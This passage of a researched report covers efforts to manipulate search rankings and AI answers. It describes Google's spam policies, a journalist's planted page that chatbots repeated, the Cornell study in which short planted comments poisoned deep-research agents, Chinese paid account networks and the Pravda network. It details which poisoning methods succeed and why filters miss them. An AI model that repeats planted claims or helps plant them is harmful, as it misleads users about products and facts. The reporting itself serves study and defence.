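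The drawback is that software can't observe a purpose, and it couldn't in 2005 either, when Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina defined spam. Google has to infer purpose from signs such as reworded copies of other sites, or several sites set up to hide how much one owner publishes. The 18 sites with 290,000 posts would be easy to judge, but a plumber's 30 generated articles about blocked drains, written partly for customers and partly for Google, would be harder.

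The rule on expired domains also depends on purpose. It forbids buying an old domain mainly to rank low-value content on the strength of its past, but Google accepts a new, original site on an old domain. The third rule, on site reputation, covered in its 2024 form pages that outsiders published on a host site "with little or no first-party oversight or involvement" to exploit the host's ranking signals. Google started to enforce it in May 2024 and widened it that November. The current version no longer requires a lack of oversight and covers outside content that is on the site mainly because of the host's established ranking. Google's reviewers now consider oversight as one factor, along with design, quality, named authors and whether the same text appears elsewhere.

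In its examples, Google would probably act against an unsigned article on a business publication's site that copies a marketplace's text about CBD oils. It would probably not act against a freelancer's cooking section on a news site, even if the section has affiliate links, as long as the author is named and the publisher takes editorial responsibility.

Google also has a milder measure than a penalty. It treats some sections of a site as if they were standalone sites, so they get no boost from the main site's reputation (*Updating our site reputation abuse policy*, Google, 2024). A section can lose visitors this way without having broken any rule.

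### A different rule in Europe

Publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are a normal source of income for news organisations, and that a penalty could remove a publisher from search almost overnight. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act on November 13, 2025, as Berry (2025) reported in *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*. The Act requires the largest platforms to treat the businesses that depend on them fairly. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that the rule appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money. A breach of the Act can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

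Google changed its enforcement from August 30, 2026. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Reuters, describes the change as an attempt to settle the case. Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), penalties that its reviewers impose under this rule no longer affect search results for people in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Elsewhere the penalty still applies, so the same page can rank differently depending on where the searcher is.

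The European arrangement resembles Google's treatment of bad links since 2016, when it began to discount them instead of lowering the whole site's ranking. It deals with the borrowed reputation and leaves publishers free to sell space. But Google says the separation isn't automatic and a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals. A short campaign on a rented section could be over before the section loses those signals. When Google announced the arrangement, it also said that applying the Act too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

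Forums and comment sections remain exempt from the site reputation rule everywhere. Google has a separate rule against spam that users post there, and it notes that site owners often don't know about such posts.

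## One planted page or comment that changes AI answers

One false page may be enough to change an AI answer. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a false article for his own website, titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He wrote that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among tech journalists and ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

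Germain was following up a tip that people all over the web were changing AI answers just by publishing posts on their own sites. He used no link farm or hacked site, and he told Scientific American in an interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that his website gets little traffic.

The subject's obscurity made this easy. Gizmodo noted in *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* that Google's figures for searches on the topic are a flat line. Germain's was the only page that matched the question well, so the reranker had no better passage to rank above it, and the language model read one confident account that no other page contradicted. Researchers call topics with so little relevant material data voids. On a question about headphones, the model would have read a page like his alongside several that disagreed.

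An engine can still decline to repeat a flattering claim when its only source is the person it describes. Claude may have discounted the page or run a different search, and an outsider can't tell which from the answer. One prank also doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, especially on questions that many people ask. For those questions, a manipulator can add text to a page that the engines already use, and researchers have measured how well that works.

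### Comments on pages that agents already read

Deep-research agents are answer engines that run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech found that an agent's many searches, and different questions on one subject, often lead to the same few forum threads and videos. A single comment is therefore less likely to get lost among the sources than the number of searches suggests.

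The researchers ran 176 questions through three open-source agents. STORM researches a subject from several perspectives, Co-STORM has several agents discuss it, and OmniThink builds a branching map of it. All three searched Google through a commercial interface and wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The questions fell into 11 groups of similar requests, phrased differently, such as how to cancel a Comcast subscription, which antivirus program to buy or where to eat Mexican food near Austin. The researchers chose subjects where people value other users' advice and manipulation could be profitable, so their figures are probably higher than they would be for an average question.

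User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 groups had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube product comparison for 11 different questions. Weight-loss supplements were the exception. STORM had one recurring user-generated page in that group and the other two agents had none, possibly because health authorities' websites filled the results.

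To test manipulation without changing any live page, the researchers built GEOSTORM, software that sits between the agent and its search results. If the results included a chosen page, GEOSTORM added a sentence of about 13 words to that page's extract before the agent read it. The sentence recommended something that does not exist, such as a Mexican restaurant named Sol Azteca, so a report could get the name only from there. If the search did not return the page, the agent saw ordinary results, and no report contained the name.

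| Agent | Pages retrieved per question | Runs in which the altered page came up | Reports with the fictional name, all runs | Reports with the fictional name, when the page came up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The 38–51% share of generated reports given in the paper's abstract covers only runs in which the search returned the altered page. Over all runs, the share was 22–37%, which is still high for one sentence on one page. When the researchers altered three pages per group, it rose to 33–46%.

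Thirteen words can influence these agents' reports because the agents read so little of each page. Reddit blocks simple automated requests, so the agents normally see only the search engine's extract, which is about 25 words long. In a further test, the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads with a longer passage added at the end. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. With three altered pages in both tests, the fictional name appeared in 30% to 53% of reports when one of those pages came up, about ten percentage points lower than the 42% to 62% for the short extracts.

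The agents also differ in how they select text. Co-STORM takes in every extract it retrieves, and it cited the altered page every time the page came up. OmniThink keeps only the three passages closest in meaning to each part of its report, and it repeated the fictional name least often. Results also varied by subject. When the altered page came up, an invented roadside-assistance service got into 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency into 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that language models are less likely to recommend an unknown coin. Still, Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* describes a Co-STORM report that listed a fictional "BananaCoin" as an emerging long-term investment.

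The simulation left out some difficulties a real manipulator would face. The researchers picked their target pages from logs of the agents' searches, which an outsider doesn't have. They also assumed that the comment stays up, although moderators may delete it before a search engine indexes it. On the other hand, they always put the text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. The age of the writing model could matter in either direction, since a stronger model might give less weight to a lone recommendation or might make better use of every source.

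After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities on medical supplements said that people were already attempting such manipulation there, and they changed their practices. The researchers then adapted 460 questions from similar communities, ran them through Co-STORM and planted a recommendation for a compound that does not exist. The altered page came up for 99 questions, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named the compound. These questions were more varied than those in the main experiment, so no single page came up as often.

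#### What the researchers did not test

Zhang and colleagues did not run the attack on any commercial product. They could not intercept the searches that OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research run on their makers' servers, and they considered it unethical to publish false recommendations where real people would read them.

Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research answered the same 176 questions. In Gemini's reports, 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%) went to user-generated pages, and 102 of those pages were cited for two or more questions in the same group. OpenAI's 176 reports cited three user-generated pages. Gemini's figures show that manipulators have pages to target, but not that Gemini would repeat a planted sentence. OpenAI's low count suggests less exposure but doesn't rule it out, because a product can read a page without citing it.

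In Germain's prank, commercial assistants repeated a planted page on a question nobody asks, while in the Cornell experiment by Zhang and colleagues, open-source agents repeated a planted sentence on questions people do ask.

### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated sites. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and reran all 176 questions on Co-STORM. The average report then drew on 10.2 pages instead of 12.5 and had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. Another language model graded the reports from 1 to 5, and the average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

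Blocking the listed sites lowered the grades by 0.04 points, which is weak support for the researchers' claim in the abstract that it "degrades the quality of generated reports". They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, and that neither the grades nor their measure of source diversity captures the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since someone asking how to cancel Comcast wants to hear from people who have done it, but the experiment didn't measure that loss. Blocking also misses sites that aren't on the list, such as small forums and hacked pages.

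A second defence is to have a language model screen retrieved text for signs of manipulation. The researchers estimated that screening only the user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls an agent makes, and screening everything would add 33% to 61%. They did not report how many planted sentences such a check would catch, but warned that it would sometimes discard text from honest users who happen to praise a brand.

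The study also tested filters based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Earlier attacks on retrieval systems often used garbled strings, which score high, so the usual filter removes high-scoring text. In this study, a model wrote the planted sentences, and they read more smoothly than people's comments, so the usual filter would keep them and remove the comments. Removing low-scoring text instead helps only a little. Given one planted and one ordinary extract, someone who always guessed that the lower-scoring one was planted would be right 62% to 68% of the time, depending on the measure. In practice nearly all extracts are honest, so most of those that such a filter flagged would be honest too.

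In the last check, the researchers measured how similar each manipulated report was to the clean report on the same question, and how similar clean reports on the same subject were to one another. The manipulated reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 and the clean pairs 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 means identical in meaning. The comparison favours the manipulated reports, because the clean pairs answered differently worded questions. Even so, it shows how little a planted sentence changes a report, for example when it adds one false restaurant to several real ones.

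### Google's new definition and its enforcement

Google's spam definition of May 15, 2026 includes attempts to manipulate AI answers, which covers pages like Germain's. Google may rank a violator's pages lower or leave them out of its results, so the rule's effect depends on how Google enforces it.

Google has been updating its automated spam-detection systems more often. It released one of these spam updates in 2025. In 2026 it released four by early October, in March, June, August and September, according to Lily Ray, a search consultant who advises companies that have lost rankings (Ray 2026, *Prediction*). The June update was the first after the new definition, but that timing alone doesn't show that Google aimed it at AI answers.

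On October 1 and 2, 2026, Google also rewrote some of its guidance to site owners. Google now calls it "critical" to check all AI-generated content by hand before publishing, including titles and image descriptions. It treats invented authors, with generated portraits or false credentials, as deception. Ray reports that Gary Illyes of Google said at a developer event that week that mass-produced content was becoming a bigger problem than link spam.

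This guidance covers what a site publishes itself. Planted comments fall under Google's policy on user-generated spam, which covers forum posts, blog comments, uploaded files and accounts on free hosting services. Google advises site owners on preventing this abuse, so most of the work falls to moderators.

The rule is hard to apply to a sentence like the one about Sol Azteca, which contains no link and looks like any diner's opinion. If Google demoted the whole thread because of one comment, it would also demote the honest replies, which are the reason agents retrieve the thread. The platform can see which account posted the comment, and that account's other posts, more easily than Google or an answer engine can.

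### Firms that rank themselves first

Germain's page was a listicle, an article that ranks or recommends several products or firms in a category, and he ranked himself first. Software companies do the same in earnest. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray collected 184 pages on which 146 brands ranked their own products, usually first. Judging by when the pages first drew visitors from search, she found that the practice took off in 2025. She also reports that Shopify, which sells software for online shops, published more than 100 articles that each named it the best platform for some purpose, and has since started to remove them.

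Ray thinks the tactic worked because few companies used to compete for such questions. Before AI search, most brands were embarrassed to show customers such an openly biased ranking. Many people were asking "what is the best help desk software?", but relatively few pages competed to answer it, as with Germain's question.

#### Search rankings since January

Around January 20, 2026, dozens of sites that relied on such lists began to lose visitors from Google. Ray analysed more than 40 of them. Kevin Indig, who writes the newsletter Growth Memo, estimates that several software brands lost 29% to 49% of their search visibility within weeks. But most of these sites had also published generated articles in bulk, and some had hundreds or thousands of lists in which they named themselves first. Ray acknowledges that the lists were only one of several possible causes. Ray had suggested in an earlier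 article, *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, that Google might turn to penalties imposed by its staff, since software may have trouble identifying the tactic.

Other figures suggest the opposite. Rijo (2026), in *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion*, reports on a study by Indig of 5.32 million rows of search data. Listicles still appeared on 55.1% of first pages of results, and the typical vendor's list had gained visitors since January. Both findings can be true if Google acted against the vendors that used listicles most and other vendors' lists picked up some of their visitors.

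#### Citations without recommendations

Ray then chose 100 questions of the form "best HR software", one for each category of business software, and used a commercial database to get Google's AI Overviews for them on April 15, May 15 and June 8, 2026. Eighty of the questions produced an AI Overview. These answers cited 323 lists in which the publisher had ranked its own product, but in 224 cases (69%) the answer did not recommend that product.

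For "best survey software", for example, the AI Overview cited two lists in which Pollfish favoured itself. It recommended Qualtrics, SurveyMonkey, Google Forms and Typeform, all of which Pollfish had named as competitors. Ray concludes that Google now chooses its sources separately from its recommendations, and that a small firm's list may now count in favour of its rivals.

In the examples Ray checked, the recommended brands generally had far more links from other sites and more mentions in AI answers than the brands that were only cited. Monday, which makes project software and has about 75,000 sites linking to it, was both cited and recommended for its list. Paylocity, a payroll company with a comparable number of links, was not. If Ray is right, Google is applying the reasoning behind PageRank when it chooses which brands to recommend, giving more weight to what others publish about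 a firm than to what the firm publishes about itself. That would protect readers from self-praise, but it would also make it harder for a good but little-known product to be recommended.

Ray's newer measurement, which again used 100 business software questions, shows a stronger effect. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that AI Overviews now cited 38% fewer self-ranking lists. In 83% of the answers that did cite one, the brand that published the list was missing from the recommendations.

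Both measurements cover one engine and one industry, and AI answers vary from one run to the next. As Rijo points out, Ray also has a commercial stake, because consultancies like hers sell help to sites that Google has demoted. The larger problem is that counting omissions doesn't show whether a list helped. Most small software firms would be missing from most answers whether or not they published a list. The rivals that "won" may also appear because they are well known, which is why the list mentioned them.

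Scrunch, a company that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, studied 10,000 pages that AI answers had cited. Rijo (2026) reports in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* that answers mentioned a brand 39% of the time when they cited the brand's own list and 19% of the time when they did not. They recommended the brand 7% of the time when they cited its list and 4% when they did not.

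These numbers conflict with Ray's less than they seem to. Even in Scrunch's data, the brand was missing from 61% of the answers that cited its list. A tactic can fail most of the time and still double a firm's chances of appearing. Scrunch's comparison also has a weakness, because an engine is more likely to cite a firm's list on questions for which the firm is a natural answer. A test that published lists for some firms chosen at random, and not for others, would settle whether the lists help.

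Google may also be further along than its competitors. In *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, based on 232,000 citations, Peec AI, which also sells tracking tools, found that self-promotional lists made up about 4% of citations in ChatGPT and 10–11% in Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, a chat version of its search. Peec AI concluded that AI search had not yet found a way to actively filter such lists, and suggested that Google might be correcting its ordinary results first and its AI answers later. Ray's October figures would fit that order, though they come from AI Overviews, not AI Mode.

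In November 2026, Google's marketing account told heads of marketing to stop publishing "Top 10" lists, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*. This was advice, and Google's spam policies do not mention listicles. A firm probably breaks no specific rule by publishing one biased list, but publishing a thousand could fall under the rule on scaled content abuse.

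The policies are also unclear about lists on other people's sites. Ray found several companies openly selling mentions and places in such lists to firms that want to influence AI answers, usually without labeling them as paid. If the mention includes a link that passes on ranking credit, the sale breaks Google's rule on link spam. A paid mention without a link would fall only under the general ban on manipulating AI answers.

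## A paid network of accounts cited by nine AI assistants

China has an organised trade in selling mentions to firms that want to appear in AI answers. A vendor writes articles recommending the client, publishes them through accounts it controls on content platforms, and then checks whether AI assistants name the client. Two reporters at the National Business Daily, 宋 and 王 (2026), interviewed nine vendors for *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* and describe a disreputable end of the market that floods small websites and accounts with articles costing a few dollars each. Nobody has a reliable figure for the trade's size. For 2025, 吕, in *治理AI“藏广告”,需要“内外兼修*, gives more than 4.2 billion yuan, while Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites a consultancy's estimate of 34.9 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion).

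The trade became a national scandal on March 15, 2026, when China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme demonstrated it with a nonexistent fitness wristband, the Apollo-9. An industry insider used software called Liqing, which anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that the insider generated more than ten fake articles and that two AI models, which the programme did not name, ranked the wristband highly within days. Germain's hot-dog page had no competition, but plenty of real firms make health wristbands, so the fake articles placed a fictional product among real ones. Still, a single televised demonstration doesn't show how much of this material real assistants use.

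Tang, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles and Georgia Tech built two tools for *GEOHUNTER* (2026). GEOHunter maps the accounts that publish paid articles, and GEOProbe asks AI assistants shopping questions and checks whether the pages they cite come from those accounts.

### Following client names from account to account

Paid articles look like any others, and no list of the accounts that publish them exists. Tang and colleagues therefore ordered two articles from a commercial vendor to promote a company they had made up, and used the accounts that published them as starting points. One account was on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other was on 360kuai, a content platform run by the search company Qihoo 360. These two articles are the only ones in the study that the researchers know to be paid.

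Every paid article has to name its client, and GEOHunter uses these names to get from one account to others. It collects an account's past articles, and a language model picks out the names that the titles seem to promote. GEOHunter drops names that ordinary writers also use often, such as well-known brands. It searches each platform for the remaining names and records every account that has one in a title. On Bilibili, 461 names led to 8,525 accounts, of which 3,574 had published something since the start of 2025.

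GEOHunter accepts a recently active account into the network if it shows at least one of three coordination signals, which are patterns across accounts that show they work together:

- Several clients. The account has promoted at least two of the clients.
- Copied titles. Another account has used the same title for the same client, or one so similar that the two share at least half of their four-character runs. (This is the overlap measure that Fetterly and colleagues applied to five-word runs.)
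- Same-day bursts. The account has posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

GEOHunter then searches the accepted accounts for more client names, and stops on each platform when few new accounts turn up. It found 3,755 accounts: 2,397 on Bilibili, 1,067 on Baijiahao (the self-publishing platform of the search company Baidu) and 291 on 360kuai. The researchers estimate that they found about 66% of the Bilibili accounts that this kind of search could reach, based on how often different names led to the same accounts.

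To test the rule, one person read the full article lists of a sample of Bilibili accounts without seeing the signals, and gave 72 of them a definite label:

| Label given by the reader | Accepted by the rule | Rejected by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Network account (65) | 60 | 5 |
| Ordinary account (7) | 5 | 2 |

Precision and recall are both 60/65, or 92.3%. These numbers look good mainly because the sample contained so few ordinary accounts. A rule that accepted all 72 accounts would have had a precision of 90.3% and a recall of 100%. The rule found most of the network accounts, but it also wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary ones, and seven is too few to measure how well it keeps honest accounts out. An honest reviewer who wrote about two of the clients would count as a network account on the first signal alone.

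The signals also don't identify an operator. If a client hired two vendors, just as link buyers often used several private blog networks, the search would join both vendors' accounts into one network. The study treats the 3,755 accounts as one operation, but the evidence supports only the claim that groups of them post in sync.

### What the accounts publish

Tang and colleagues collected the articles of 2,016 of the accounts and excluded 31 accounts that belonged to real news outlets. The remaining 1,985 had published about 733,000 articles. The researchers classified 466,357 of these as paid placements, a figure best read as an estimate. Only 11% of the placements name a known client in the title. They inferred the rest from the format of the title, a classifier trained on a language model's labels, or the account's history. One person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels,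 but most articles in the sample were placements, so the agreement score corrected for chance was only 0.52.

Older search spam mostly promoted gambling, pornography, counterfeits and unlicensed drugs. In this network, 96% of the placements for lesser-known clients promote ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, cat food, liver pills, loans and exam courses. GEO vendors also advertise there, with 2,628 placements since 2025. On the Bilibili accounts, excluding those that mostly post car makers' press releases, listicles rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Chinese assistants began to search the web over the same period. Most of the rise in listicles came from new accounts, and accounts that were already active hardly changed what they posted.

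The median network account on Bilibili has 9 followers, compared with 913 for the real news outlets there. Many have names that resemble news outlets or experts, and they mix placements with reposted news so that the page looks like a trade publication. The first article on 68% of the Bilibili accounts was a placement. An account with 9 followers is useless for ordinary advertising, so its articles are useful to advertisers only if a search engine or an AI assistant finds them. This argument is weaker on Baijiahao, where the median account has thousands of followers.

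#### Posting in step

For each client, the researchers measured coordination as the share of an account's active weeks in which another account also posted about that client. Busy accounts often overlap by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers shifted each account's calendar forward by a random number of weeks, wrapping the end around to the start. This keeps the number and spacing of active weeks but removes any agreement between accounts about when to post. On Bilibili, the typical client had an overlap of 61.5%, compared with 29.4% with the shifted calendars. For 98 of 175 clients, the overlap was higher than chance would produce 95% of the time, and about 9 clients would pass this test by luck.

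The test is partly circular, because GEOHunter had used simultaneous posting to select some of the accounts. Tang and colleagues repeated it without the accounts that had qualified only through same-day bursts, and 101 of 174 clients still passed. After a correction for running many tests at once, 84 clients still passed on Bilibili, but the pattern was much weaker elsewhere, with 16 of 106 passing on Baijiahao and none of 124 on 360kuai.

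The timing of the copies is harder to explain innocently. Titles of Bilibili placements reappeared on Baijiahao 1,394 times, 49% of them within an hour. Across the three platforms, 363 pairs of accounts shared at least five titles, and the median copy within a pair appeared 32 minutes after the original. If the copies had appeared on random dates from the same client's campaign, the median gap would have been 282 days. One Baijiahao account had published 17 articles, and 16 had the same titles as articles on the Bilibili account where the search started, typically published half a minute apart. The researchers compared titles, so the texts may differ.

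### What the assistants cited

Tang and colleagues wrote nine questions like "which liver-pill brand is good?", each about a category in which one of the network's clients sells, and modelled the wording on the network's own titles. In October 2026 they put the questions to nine assistants, generally three times each. They could not test Doubao, ByteDance's popular assistant, because it blocks access from outside mainland China.

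The researchers could retrieve 1,580 different pages that the assistants cited. The share that came from the network depends on the definition. The strict definition counts only pages published by a network account, which limits it to the three platforms that GEOHunter searched, and gives 4.5%. The extended definition adds pages elsewhere whose title closely matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account, and gives 7.2%. The broad definition adds every page that mentions the client at all, including honest reviews and news reports, and gives 20%.

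In a second round, the researchers asked one question for each of 14 clients with long-running campaigns, and counted how often the answers named the client and how often they named a leading brand in the category that was not a client:

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
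| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | not counted | not counted |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

The count of nine assistants holds only under the broad definition. ChatGPT cited no page that the researchers could trace to the network by author, title or byline. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, models from 2024, and the Gemini answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rows for both assistants describe old systems.

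Wenxin stands out because it draws heavily on Baidu's own platform, Baijiahao, which received 27% of its citations in the first round. Among the accounts that had published for the clients in question, 13 of the 62 on Baijiahao were cited by at least one assistant, compared with only 4 of the 391 on Bilibili. Most of the other assistants reached the network's articles through copies on news portals and other sites that GEOHunter had not searched.

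### Why the figures show exposure, not effect

Across the eight assistants in the second round, answers named the client, typically a little-known brand, 52% of the time and the category leader 68% of the time. The study can't show whether the campaigns helped, because it has no answers from before they began and no similar brands that bought nothing. A brand may appear because of its placements, or because it sells well and attracts genuine reviews. The gap between clients and leaders could also be chance, since there were only 14 questions and the results differed widely between them.

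The number of placements gives little support to the vendors' claims, because clients with more placements did not appear more often in answers. Among the 14 clients, the correlation was slightly negative and well within chance. The researchers also sorted 40 clients into four groups by number of placements, and three assistants named them in 11 of 30, 11 of 29, 5 of 30 and 13 of 30 answers. The product category mattered much more. Answers nearly always named the client for exam courses and home storage devices but rarely did for cat food and air conditioners, and Tang and colleagues could not find out why.

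This doesn't prove that placements are useless. Every brand in these tests was a client, so the tests compare buying some placements with buying many. The first ten articles might produce most of the effect, as they apparently did for the Apollo-9, and the next thousand might add very little.

Answers that cited a page mentioning the client named the client 59% of the time, compared with 15% for answers that cited no such page. As with Scrunch's figures on self-promotional lists, the cited pages may have shaped the answers, or some brands may already be prominent in their category. Only an experiment like Cornell Tech's, which used a fictional restaurant, could distinguish between these explanations.

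Vendors face the same problem when they prove their work to clients. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), reports that a vendor asks the assistant a question before the campaign, when the brand is absent, and again afterwards, and counts the job as delivered if the brand now appears. In the study by Tang and colleagues, three runs of the same question on the same assistant matched on whether the client was named in only 71% of cases. In the rest, a before-and-after demonstration could succeed even if the vendor had published no articles.

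*厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (陈 and 朱, 2026), by two competition-law researchers at Nankai University, argues that publishing true information to win AI recommendations is not in itself illegal. Invented rankings and reviews can count as false advertising even if no assistant repeats them. Accusing a vendor of disrupting the assistant itself takes more evidence. The paper suggests combining repeated tests over time with the vendor's posting records, because a single answer is not enough proof.

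### The campaign against "AI poisoning"

On April 30, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, started a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its notice, in GMT8 Press' English version, *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists malicious marketing through GEO as a form of "AI data poisoning". It also faults AI services that don't cross-check the sources they cite. The regulator reported in July that the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, but did not say how many of these involved poisoning (中国网信网, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*, 2026).

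The trade continued after the broadcast, and the number of network accounts publishing placements each month did not fall. The Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the scandal had made the trade better known, and that vendors had switched to phrases such as "source management". The programme had used ranked lists as its example, and the share of Bilibili placements with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with a buyer's question in the title rose from 14% to 22%.

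The campaign for a bicycle brand that the researchers call Client 2 changed quickly. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 placements for the brand. Many described a supposedly traditional hierarchy of bicycle makers, "one king and four queens", with the client as king. The campaign kept posting rankings for months after the broadcast, but in the first days of September, 71 of 80 new placements took other forms. Many warned that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained the client's "real" standing. Of the 27 accounts that posted the new titles, 16 had posted rankings for the same client in August.

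Tang and colleagues note that the switch coincided with the regulator's September 2 bulletin, which they say names GEO marketing. But the bulletin, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), mentions neither GEO nor data poisoning. That wording is in the April notice. The closest match in the bulletin is a case about software that runs fake accounts automatically. The bulletin is therefore a weak explanation for the switch, and the client may have ordered something different.

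Other responses are too recent to judge. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes voluntary Chinese standards for vendors' contracts, pricing and measurements. *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (寻空, 2026) reports that on October 17 DeepSeek opened its own search service to developers and promised to filter out GEO manipulation. DeepSeek had the lowest share of network pages in the study, but the researchers first queried it two days after that announcement, so they can't tell whether a filter was responsible.

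### Old mapping methods and new citation checks

GEOHunter works much like the mapping of private blog networks, but uses the client's name instead of the link to the customer's site. Links are easier to work with because each leads to exactly one site, and few people link to an obscure shop by accident. Names are ambiguous, and honest people often mention brands, so GEOHunter also needs the three signals.

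A vendor who knows the three signals can avoid them by using each account for only one client, having a language model reword every title, and spreading posts over several weeks. This would require many more accounts, but accounts are cheap. The network has probably had no reason to do this so far. The platforms could still check how each account was registered and where its user logs in from.

Checking an answer against its citations fails for a different reason. This check tests whether the cited page supports the sentence. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the "one king and four queens" story in two of three runs. The pages it cited contain that story, so the answer passes.

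Asking for a second source, as the regulator's complaint about cross-checking suggests, doesn't necessarily help either. In one of those runs, Wenxin cited both a network account on Baijiahao and a page on the car site PCauto, but the two pages share a passage of 2,630 characters, so they are effectively one source. Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants merge such copies before writing the answer and consider the publishing account's history as well as the site it is on.

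Independent evidence sometimes leads assistants to contradict the network's claims. When asked about the same bicycles, Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advisory client of the network was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalised it, though some also cited articles defending the firm. Most brands of cat food or face masks have no such record.

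## The Pravda network and the dispute over why chatbots cite it

The Pravda network, named after the Russian word for "truth", spreads pro-Kremlin news through seemingly independent websites. Like the Chinese accounts that publish for paying clients, it consists of many outlets with few readers. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers it.

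### Millions of articles and few readers

*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (American Sunlight Project, 2025) counted 97 sites in the network, on 182 domains and subdomains. Most target one country, such as Estonia or Burkina Faso. Others target a language, an institution such as NATO, or a politician such as Emmanuel Macron. Software fills the sites entirely with items copied from Telegram channels and Russian media such as RT and TASS, translated for each audience.

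To estimate the network's output, the nonprofit's researchers counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours. The sites averaged 213 articles, ranging from 3 on the site for Guinea-Bissau to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site. At that average, 97 sites would publish about 20,700 articles every two days, or 3.8 million a year. The researchers printed 20,273, which is the figure for 95 sites, and "more than 3.6 million". The Serbian site supplied over half of the articles in the sample, so ten other sites could have given a very different total. The researchers think their estimate is too low because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

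Hardly anyone reads these articles. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. A month later it was publishing about 1,700 articles a day. Sixty-seven of the sites linked to their own Telegram channels, and the median channel had eight subscribers.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's most likely audience is the crawlers that collect text for search engines and language models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming". As evidence, it pointed to the sites' small readership and poor usability. They have no search function, scrolling often fails, and machine translation leaves errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS. The report also considers two other motives, which could apply at the same time: filling the web with pro-Russian material so that other sites quote it, and making claims more believable through repetition.

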